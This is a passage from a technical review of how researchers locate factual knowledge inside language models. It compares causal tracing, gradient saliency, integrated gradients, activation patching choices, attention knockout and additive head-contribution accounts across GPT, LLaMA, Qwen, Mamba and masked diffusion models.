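Causal tracing points to the last token of the subject's name. The MSM averages can't confirm this, because they combine all the words in the name. Suppose a four-token name has an average score 2.56 times that of the other words. All four tokens might score 2.56, or three might score 1, like an ordinary word, and the other 7.24. In the second case, the average wouldn't show whether the high-scoring token was the first or the last.

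The average MSM for subject words would look the same whether or not the last token was usually the important one. In "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, causal tracing picked out the first word. A high MSM at "Mitsubishi" would raise the average, and so would a high MSM at the last token of "The Space Needle".

The category of other words is just as broad. In "What genre is author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti most known for in his writing?", it includes "genre", which specifies the kind of answer, along with "is", "for" and "in". If "genre" scored as high as the author's name, the low scores of the small words could hide that. Comparing the subject with the words that express the relation would be more informative than comparing it with everything else.

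The averages also come without a measure of spread, so they don't show how often a subject word has the highest score in its question. Either a modest advantage in most questions or a very large one in a few could produce the same ratio.

### The middle-layer pattern

A gradient can measure sensitivity to any vector in the computation, not only to the embeddings. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the MSM for each token at every layer of Phi-1.3B. They rescaled the values in each sentence from 0 to 1 and plotted them as heatmaps. Subject words stood out in the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues connect with the finding from causal tracing that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject.

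The two results do point to the same region, but part of the pattern follows from the architecture. As with causal tracing, a final-layer hidden state inside the question can't affect the answer, so its gradient is exactly zero. Scores for the subject's name therefore have to fall to zero by the end of the network, wherever the model retrieves the fact. (The last token of the question is different, because the model uses its hidden state to predict the start of the answer.)

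The architecture doesn't require the scores to be higher in the middle layers than in the early ones, so that part of the pattern is more interesting. But it doesn't show that the middle layers retrieve the fact. A large gradient, like a large indirect effect, can occur whether a hidden state contains the fact or only identifies the subject, and the MSM heatmaps include no test comparable to freezing the MLPs.

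### Subject words in the 2026 version

Because of these measurements, the 2025 version of PERMU perturbs the subject's words. In the main text of the 2026 version, PERMU instead calculates the MSM for every token in a question and perturbs the 40% with the highest scores, whatever words they belong to.

These selections may overlap a good deal with the subject's name, but they can't always match it. In a 20-token question with a five-token name, the top 40% is eight tokens, so at least three lie outside the name. The selection could also miss part of the name. With this rule, the method no longer depends on the subject being the most sensitive part of each question.

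Wang and colleagues now report the measurements on subject words in an appendix and use them to justify a faster variant that perturbs all the subject's tokens without scoring them. On a small TOFU task with Phi-1.3B, training took about 24 seconds with the variant and 156 seconds with the full method, and most of the extra time went on computing the MSM. They point out that the scores could be calculated once before training, which would save much of that time.

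The faster variant requires the subject words to be identified. TOFU and ZsRE come with subject labels, and for Harry Potter the researchers used character names. They went back to the MSM for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and for MUSE, which they used to test the removal of book passages, because the subjects in those texts were either unclear or scattered across long sentences. The assumption that a fact has one subject, with one last token, works well for short factual questions but much less well for ordinary prose.

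The appendix concludes that subject tokens are "key carriers of factual memory". This goes further than the evidence, because the MSM shows only that the answer depends on the name, which would be true wherever the model stored the fact.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the slope at a single point, so it can be misleading. Suppose a model's output equals some input $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, and stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient method would give the input a score of zero, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

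Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, are meant to solve this problem. The method chooses a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual vector. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance moved. For a vector $h$ with baseline $h'$ and an output $F$, dimension $k$ receives the score

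$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (h_k - h'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_k}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output changes. In general, the scores for all dimensions add up to the change in output, $F(h) - F(h')$.

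Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to GPT-2 XL, using prompts about people, a company and a brand. They scored whole hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, approximated each integral with 50 steps, and took the model's predicted token as the output. The resulting heatmaps were scattered, and they concluded that integrated gradients pick up local features but miss the larger pattern that causal tracing reveals.

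The scatter may be partly due to how the heatmaps were drawn. They show the norm, or overall length, of each hidden state's vector of scores, and a norm ignores signs. A state whose dimensions contribute +0.5 and −0.5 has no net effect on the output, but its norm is about 0.71. A state with a single contribution of +0.3 does affect the output, but its norm is only 0.3, so it would look less important on the heatmap.

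Averaging over many steps doesn't seem to make the difference. Park and Jo's simpler score, which agreed with causal tracing, is equivalent to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and a single step at the actual activation. But they studied other models, so we can't tell from this comparison what went wrong in GPT-2 XL.

Gradients and causal tracing may also disagree somewhat even when both are implemented perfectly, because they test different things. Causal tracing restores one hidden state while the rest of the subject is still corrupted, which tests whether that state is enough to recover the answer. Gradient methods usually change one state while everything else is intact, which is closer to testing whether that state is necessary. Suppose two hidden states both carry the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and the model can answer from either. Restoring either one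 would bring back "Seattle", so both would have large indirect effects. But both would have small gradients, because disturbing one alone would change very little while the other still supplied the answer. Hochman and colleagues found that models often retrieve a fact in more than one way, so this situation may be common.

The MSM results are compatible with the scattered maps, though they look more favourable to gradients. Wang and colleagues averaged over whole datasets and found typical gradients 1.4 to 1.6 times as long for subject words as for other words. A difference of that size can be clear in an average but hard to see in a single prompt's heatmap, where scores vary from token to token for many other reasons.

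## Choosing the perturbation and the outcome measure

Anyone who runs causal tracing has to decide how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the answer and how many layers to restore at once. The original GPT-2 XL map used Gaussian noise, the probability of the correct object and, for the MLPs, windows of ten layers. Other choices can give a noticeably different map.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied all three. Activation patching is the general term for copying hidden states, or the outputs of parts of a layer, from one run of a model into another. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' prompts. One pair asks which cities the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are in. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, so each can serve as the corrupted version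 of the other. GPT-2 XL assigned the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% on the original sample.

### Noise or another subject

Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation, instead of their usual three, barely lowered the probability of the answer, so restoring a state could recover almost nothing. Uniform noise and noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings had smaller effects than their usual noise, but the effects were still large enough to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that a model can sometimes still answer correctly when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments.

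Reported noise levels are also hard to compare. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report 0.025, while Hase and colleagues report 0.094 and say they followed the same procedure.

A more serious concern is that noisy embeddings correspond to no real token, so the model processes inputs unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda tested this on a different task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Attention heads called name movers attend to the right name and copy it into the answer. On normal prompts, they gave Mary an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made John the right answer, and the heads attended to John as they had to Mary. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, they gave similar attention to Mary (0.26) and John (0.21).

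Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers. This recovered the whole effect after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49), presumably because the noise had also damaged other inputs to the name movers. They call this evidence tentative, but it shows how the same component can look about half as important under noise as under replacement.

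For factual recall, the difference was reversed. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. GPT-2 Large showed a similar gap. But noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, since replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper when GPT-J did addition and subtraction.

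Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the original peak is an illusion. One alternative explanation is that replacement is a harder test. When Kinkakuji Temple replaces the Eiffel Tower in the prompt, the rest of the corrupted run favors "Kyoto", and the restored MLP outputs have to outweigh that evidence, whereas noise usually doesn't favor a competing answer.

The early site doesn't depend on noise, at least when researchers restore whole hidden states. It appeared when Meng and colleagues swapped Megan Rapinoe for Shaquille O'Neal instead of adding noise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which avoids noise because it may affect the computation, also reports strong effects at the last subject token in early to middle layers. So comparing noise with replacement casts more doubt on the sharp peak in the middle-layer MLPs than on the importance of the last subject token.

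Replacement has a weakness too, because the map depends on the substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching can only find components that handle the *difference* between the two prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads will find components that distinguish the two people, but will miss any that establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, replacing the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower would hide anything the model does because the subject is a tower. Replacing the Space Needle with Pike Place Market would be useless, since the answer would still be "Seattle". Trying several substitutes helps, provided each has the same number of tokens as the original subject.

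Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but noise remains common. Park and Jo (2026) used noise of three standard deviations, as did Lu, Modarressi and colleagues in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026).

### Probability or logit difference

The main alternative to the probability of the correct answer is the logit difference, which compares the raw scores of two possible answers. If $r$ is the correct answer and $r'$ is a chosen wrong answer, then

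$$\mathrm{LD}(r, r') = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

Suppose the correct answer is "Seattle", the wrong one is "Paris", and the only other token with a non-negligible probability is "the". In this invented example, restoring a hidden state at either "le" or "Need" changes the logits as follows.

| Run | Seattle | Paris | the | P(Seattle) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.2% | −1 |
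| Restored at "le" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33.3% | 0 |
| Restored at "Need" | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11.4% | +1 |

Measured by probability, "le" matters far more than "Need", with a gain of 29 percentage points against 7, but "Need" matters twice as much when measured by logit difference, with a gain of 2 against 1. The state at "le" mostly makes the model more likely to name a city, which raises "Seattle" at the expense of "the" but raises "Paris" almost as much. The state at "Need" separates the two cities more, but "the" still has most of the probability.

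Both rankings are valid, but they suit different questions. The general shift towards cities is part of how the model comes to output "Seattle" at all. It doesn't help explain how the model distinguishes Seattle from Paris, so the logit difference, which removes most of that shift, is more useful for that question.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 XL, where Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

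| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Under both kinds of corruption, the last subject token appears more important when the outcome is measured by probability than by the logit difference. GPT-J showed the same tendency. With noise and the logit difference, the middle subject tokens have a larger summed effect than the last one, although a name can have several middle tokens and only one last token. The sums also include the first few layers, where the effects are large in GPT-2 because its first MLP strongly influences the output on any task.

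The ratios are higher for replacement than for noise on both measures. Replacement therefore flattens the peak across layers but makes the last token stand out more from the middle of the name.

Probability also responds unevenly to equal changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Because a probability can't fall below zero, it can also hide components that work against the correct answer. In one version of the John and Mary task, replacing all the names cut the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Restoring a harmful head could hardly lower it further, so measuring probability missed both heads known to oppose the right name, while measuring the logit difference detected them.

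The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a high logit, and any intervention that damages the model may lower that logit and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this. Lu and colleagues did so for one component of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Restoring it improved the logit difference by 0.463, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the correct answer and 0.069 from a lower one for the wrong answer. The recovery was therefore mostly real, although the correct answer never became the model's top choice.

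The measure doesn't always matter this much. On a task about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, *Weight Patching* (2026) reports nearly identical maps from two very different measures, one comparing internal vectors and the other the model's whole output distribution. Neither measure is the plain probability or the logit difference, so the result doesn't show which of those two to use.

### One layer or a window

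When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked weakly or not at all in the middle layers, whichever corruption and measure they used. Restoring larger windows of layers gave larger effects, as Hase and colleagues also found in GPT-J.

A window of layers usually has a larger effect than the sum of its layers' separate effects. With noise as the perturbation and probability as the outcome measure, the peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks from adding up single layers. For the other combinations of perturbation and measure, the window peaks were typically at least 20% higher than the summed ones.

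Restoring a window of layers together can raise the probability of the correct answer by more than the sum of the gains from restoring each layer alone, and part of this difference can come from the probability scale. Suppose "Seattle" starts at 5%, and restoring each of five layers adds 1 to its logit while the other logits stay the same. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 12.5%, a gain of 7.5 points, so the five separate gains add up to about 38 points. Restoring all five together raises it to 89%, a gain of 84 points, which is more than twice the sum even though the layers don't interact in this example.

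The scale can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda saw an excess with the logit difference as well. They suggest two other explanations. If only layer 15 is restored, the MLP in layer 16 still receives a largely corrupted hidden state and adds a corrupted output. Restoring a window of layers overwrites that output too. The layers may also jointly do something that none can do alone, such as gradually building a vector that later layers detect. In either case, the effect belongs to the window as a whole, and a peak "at layer 17" in a map made with ten-layer windows only marks where the window was centred.

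Windows also distort the map near the edges of the model. Hase and colleagues explain that, in a ten-layer window, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layers 1 to 4 even if the real contribution comes from layer 1. When they used smaller windows in GPT-J, many of the peaks near layers 5 and 24 moved towards the first and last layers. Some facts that seem to peak in the early-middle layers may do so only because of the window.

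Even a single layer can be too large a unit to restore, because layers with similar effects can differ in how much each component contributes. Lu and colleagues restored layers at the last prompt token in mixture-of-experts models, then tested the separate subnetworks, called experts, inside those layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert accounted for about half of the best layer's effect. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they had singled out helped less than other active experts in the same layer, and only the pair chosen by the router did reliably better than alternatives.

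### Corrupting other words

Subject noise traces information from the subject's name. To trace the relation, researchers can corrupt the words that express it. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) does this in GPT-2 XL and reports that nearly all the effect is at the last relation token.

The relation map doesn't contradict the subject map. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on the last five words can't affect the hidden states at "The Space Needle", because those positions come earlier. The states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them has no effect. The relation map would therefore show no effect at the last subject token even if the model retrieved every fact there. A strong effect at "of" in the final layers is also guaranteed, as in the subject map, because "of" is both the last relation token and the last prompt token.

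Corrupting the year in a prompt gives a third pattern across token positions. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) reports that restoring the subject and year positions helps most, while restoring the relation words helps only modestly.

The number of tokens in the subject's name also affects the results. If the name is a single token, such as "Paris", restoring its embedding undoes the corruption completely and recovers the entire total effect. A sample with many single-token names will therefore show strong early-layer effects at the last subject token by construction. Longer names avoid this, but what each token's hidden state contains depends on the architecture. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that in mT5 the first subject token matters almost as much as the last. A likely reason is that mT5's encoder lets positions attend to later ones, so even the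 first token's hidden states can reflect the whole name.

When the subject comes late in the prompt, the hidden state at its last token may already contain the answer. In "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", the model has processed the question by the time it reaches "le", the last token of "Needle", so a strong effect there could mean that the hidden state contains "Seattle" rather than general information about the tower. If the name ends the prompt, the last subject token is also the last prompt token, and the early and late sites are at the same position.

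If a prompt mentions the Space Needle twice and the noise covers only one mention, the model may still get the answer from the other. Corrupting a different mention can also change which components appear important. In the John and Mary task, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three in five of the six combinations of corruption and measure that Zhang and Nanda tried.

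### Enough, or needed

Causal tracing tests whether a clean state is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse experiment, which puts a corrupted state into a clean run, tests whether the clean state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests aren't symmetric.

They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, because it already reflects both words. But corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so all of them are necessary.

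The last subject token resembles the neuron in this example. Its restored state includes everything the clean run had computed from the whole name up to that layer. "Space" may be just as necessary for identifying the tower, but restoring it would do little while "Needle" is still noisy. A restoration map therefore highlights places where the model has already combined information, and can show little effect at the tokens that supplied it.

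Backup components cause the opposite problem. In the John and Mary task, when researchers disable a name mover, other heads that normally do little take over part of its job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation by later layers during factual recall. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a component that normally adds 2 to the correct logit would lower it by only 0.6. The component would then look minor when removed, even though restoring it could be enough to rescue the answer.

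Compensation isn't confined to a few tasks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it in several models on ordinary text and finds that, although incomplete and noisy, it hides components that other measures identify as critical. Results also depend on whether researchers remove a state by replacing it with zeros, its average over many prompts, or the state from another prompt. Zeros carry the same risk as noise, since the model may never produce such a state. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of replacement changed the apparent location.

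### A checklist for published maps

- Which prompts did the researchers trace? A correct answer can still be a guess, as it may have been for Madame de Montesson.
- Does the map show one fact or an average? *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual traces lack the clear two-site pattern.
- Which words did they corrupt, and did the corruption reliably ruin the answer? A map that survives both noise and several replacements is much stronger evidence.
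- Do probability and logit difference agree? If not, did the correct answer's logit rise, or did the wrong one's fall?
- How many layers did they restore at once, and what did single layers show?
- Which bright or dark cells follow from the architecture or the position of the corrupted words?
- Did they choose the best layer and measure its effect on the same prompts? Lu and colleagues chose theirs on 128 prompts and tested it on another 128.
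- Did they try removal as well as restoration, and did they restore unrelated states as a control? *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends both. In Lu and colleagues' control, an expert's contribution taken from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.032, compared with +0.463 for the matching fact.

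## How a fact moves from the subject to the end of the prompt

Causal tracing usually finds one site at the subject's name and another at the end of the prompt, with little in between. Only attention can carry information about the Space Needle from "le", the last token of its name, to "of", the last token of the prompt, but the trace doesn't show what information is carried. Attention could carry the city itself, or a general description of the tower from which the model still has to pick out the city.

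In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut connections between token positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to study how a fact reaches the end of the prompt. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. They concluded that recall has three steps. Early MLPs build up information about the subject at its last token, the last prompt position takes in the relation, and attention then uses the relation to extract the answer from the subject.

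### Blocking attention between positions

Each attention layer in GPT-2 XL has 25 heads. At each position $r$, a head gives a score $s_{r,c}$ to every position $c$ that it can read from, then converts the scores into weights:

$$A_{r,c} = \frac{e^{s_{r,c}}}{\sum_{k \le r} e^{s_{r,k}}}$$

A higher weight means that more information from $c$ reaches $r$. To block a connection, Geva and colleagues set its score to $-\infty$ in every head of the layer, which makes the weight zero. The other weights increase so that they still add up to 100%. If the weights for "of" were 50% on the name, 30% on "city" and 20% on "of" itself, blocking the name would raise the other two to 60% and 40%.

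This method, attention knockout, adds no noise to the prompt. It tests where information moves, whereas causal tracing locates it. The researchers blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because if they had blocked only one, the layers around it could still have carried the same information.

Preventing the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Preventing it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the prompt.

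The timing helps explain the shape of the tracing heatmap. Restoring "le" in an early layer works because attention at "of" has not read it yet. After attention has read it, restoring "le" no longer helps, because only the states at "of" still affect the prediction.

A 60% drop also leaves some of the probability unexplained. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have crossed between the positions in layers below the blocked window. It could also have travelled through the words in between.

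### What builds up at the last subject token

To see what the subject's hidden state contains, the researchers converted it into token probabilities the same way the model converts its final hidden state, then looked at the 50 most probable tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last subject token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher there than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. Some of these associations are already in the embeddings. The highest rate for any single embedding in each name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, so the layers supply much of the rest.

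MLPs add most of the information about the subject at its last token. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with the earlier freezing test by Meng and colleagues, though it points more to MLPs across the early layers than to a narrow band in the middle.

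A high attributes rate shows only that the hidden state is about the right subject. "Stark" might appear because the model has stored Iron Man's real name, or because the two names often occur together. Converting the hidden state into tokens is also approximate, especially in early layers.

### Extracting one attribute

Geva and colleagues next tested whether attention delivers the answer itself. At every layer, they converted the attention output at the last position into token scores and counted an extraction whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, attention produced at least one extraction for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs at the same position.

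Blocking the last position from reading the subject reduced the attention figure from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking it from reading the other words reduced the figure to 31.5%. When the last position could read only itself and the last subject token, the figure was 44.4%, so those two positions preserved about two-thirds of the extractions. The 30.2% that remained without the subject may include guesses from the relation, or cases where the words between the subject and the last position had already picked up information about the subject.

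Attention seems to extract the answer even when many other tokens rank above it in the subject's hidden state. When an extraction occurred, the answer's average rank in that state was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A few very low ranks could distort that average, but another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave the attention layers the subject's hidden states from earlier in the network, before the MLPs had finished adding to them, extraction fell by up to 50%. Using early states for the other words reduced extraction less.

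Part of the association may also be in the attention heads' weights. The researchers checked whether any head's weights, applied to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, ranked the answer among the top ten tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The check is approximate because heads read hidden states, which differ considerably from the raw embeddings by those layers. Still, it suggests that a fact can depend on the weights of both the MLPs that process "le" and the heads that read from it.

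### Answers as sums

On this account, the relation selects one of the many attributes at the last subject token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue in *Summing Up the Facts* that much of the process is less selective, with several components each adding partial support for the answer. The correct token gets the highest score because most of these components support it.

They studied 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. A transformer's final hidden state is a sum of the outputs of its components, and its conversion into logits is nearly linear. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each component adds directly to each logit. They also divided each head's contribution among the tokens it reads. If a head gives weight $\alpha_j$ to position $j$ and takes the vector $v_j$ from it, the head adds approximately

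$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j \cdot u_o)$$

to the logit of token $o$, where $u_o$ is the output vector for that token. Each term in the sum belongs to one position in the prompt.

They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads read mostly from the subject and add its attributes whether or not the question asks for them. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
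- Relation heads read mostly from the relation and promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLPs promote many answers of the right kind, much as relation heads do.

After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the information one mixed head read from the relation added 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball". The information it read from the subject added 0.40 to "basketball" and less to any other token. Together, these contributions came to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the subject's contribution put "basketball" ahead.

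The model's wrong answers also fit this account. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, its top three tokens were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". Both wrong answers are partly right, since "Belgium" is a country and "Paris" is where the tower stands.

The two accounts disagree about what the relation does, but much of the evidence from 2023 fits both. Geva and colleagues converted the output of a whole attention layer into tokens, which in GPT-2 XL combines the outputs of 25 heads. "Seattle" could rank first because one head selected it or because several heads each added a little. Blocking the relation would reduce extraction in either case. Chughtai and colleagues' results count against selection, since they found only a handful of cases in which a head's attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all involving countries. They also found subject, relation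 and mixed heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the disagreement isn't just due to studying different models.

### What this means for a single location

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit.

More than half of the total therefore came from relation heads and MLPs, which hardly distinguish between subjects. But the choice between Seattle and Paris still depends mainly on what other heads read from the subject.

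The shares also count only direct contributions. If an MLP at "le" supplies the city and a head carries it to "of", the contribution counts entirely toward the head's share, so the shares don't measure how much the early site contributes.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution and measured how much the model's loss rose. They cut only the direct path to the output because other components can compensate for a fuller removal. Three of the eight relations they report show how much the results vary:

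| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

They say that removing any one group significantly harms performance, but increases of 11% and 17% are small compared with the others. Some facts seem to depend on the subject heads much more than others do. Each relation also has only 6 to 15 subjects. The boundary between head types is partly arbitrary, because a head counts as a subject or relation head if one source contributes more than ten times as much as the other.

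If the additive account is broadly right, restoring the last subject token brings back one important part of a sum. The other parts remain because the noise doesn't change the relation's embeddings.

The route also seems to run in only one direction. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest, on evidence they describe as indirect, that training on the first sentence strengthens the components that read "A" and produce "B" without building any that work the other way. A model might then retrieve "Seattle" at the last token of "The Space Needle" but fail to retrieve the tower's name at "Seattle".

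### Facts that pass through the relation

The outputs of relation heads in Pythia-2.8b mostly did not depend on the subject. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model performed no worse on average.

In the larger Pythia-6.9b, though, one head that read only from the relation promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that information about the athlete had already moved to the relation words. When they blocked the relation tokens from reading the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. So the fact, or something close to it, can reach the end of the prompt through the word "sport", without the last position reading it directly from the name.

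Other work gives the relation a larger role. *Relation Also Knows* criticises the view that relations only help to map knowledge about the subject onto an answer. It claims to be the first study of what models recall from the relation itself, although *Summing Up the Facts* had described relation heads six months earlier. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) revisits how to divide attention's contribution among source tokens, which it describes as still unclear.

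The words after the name may matter more when the name is short. Choe and colleagues traced 100 facts whose subjects were single tokens and saw a larger effect at the token immediately after the subject in every model they tested this way. They suggest that a one-token name gives the model too few positions in which to accumulate information, so it accumulates some at the next token. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

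### Llama, Qwen and Mamba

Choe and colleagues studied 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found that Qwen departed most from the usual pattern, because of its strong early attention effects. DeepSeek's distilled models largely followed the pattern of the Qwen or LLaMA models they started from.

The freezing test seemed to contradict this. The researchers froze either attention or the MLPs in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect each freeze removed.

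| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The MLPs look just as necessary in Qwen as in LLaMA. Choe and colleagues, who doubt that freezing is a fair test of attention, then zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention outputs reduced that number substantially in Qwen, and they concluded that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention.

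The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Early attention also assembles the name, so blocking that attention would leave the MLPs without a complete name to look up, even if they stored every fact. The same knockout caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where restoring early attention had shown no clear effect.

The single-token subjects provide some evidence against this objection. Their names have no tokens to combine, yet early attention still had stronger effects in Qwen than in the GPT models. Qwen's attention therefore probably does more than combine the tokens of a name, but the losses in the table suggest that it works alongside the MLPs instead of replacing them.

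Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, and found that none consistently separated the models with strong early attention from the rest. LLaMA and Qwen, for example, use the same type of attention.

Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the knockout method to two versions of Mamba and to GPT-2. In all three models, blocking information from the subject to the final token in fairly late layers noticeably lowers the probability of the answer.

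*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* reports that no single component in a Mamba layer has strong effects only at the early site, whereas the MLPs in GPT models do. At the last subject token, blocking any of three internal paths before about layer 27 significantly reduces the effect of a restored state. Hidden states at that token have strong effects up to layer 46 and almost none afterwards, so the handover to later tokens is still clear.

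### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are a harder test of the idea that the last subject token is special. They start with a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over several steps, and every position can attend to the positions before and after it. The first token of "The Space Needle" can therefore reflect the whole name, so the last token no longer has the advantage of being the earliest one that can.

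In June 2026, Park and Jo compared two of these models with conventional models of similar size, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights, while LLaDA's started from scratch.

The researchers followed the usual tracing procedure, with noise of three standard deviations, and kept only facts that each model answered correctly. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask token.

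All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly due to MLPs in the early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly due to attention in the upper layers. Qwen and Dream also had a smaller early attention effect, which fits the results for other Qwen models.

The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. The table divides each model's facts into thirds by the model's confidence before the noise, and gives the site's peak for each third as a percentage of the probability that the noise removed.

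| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

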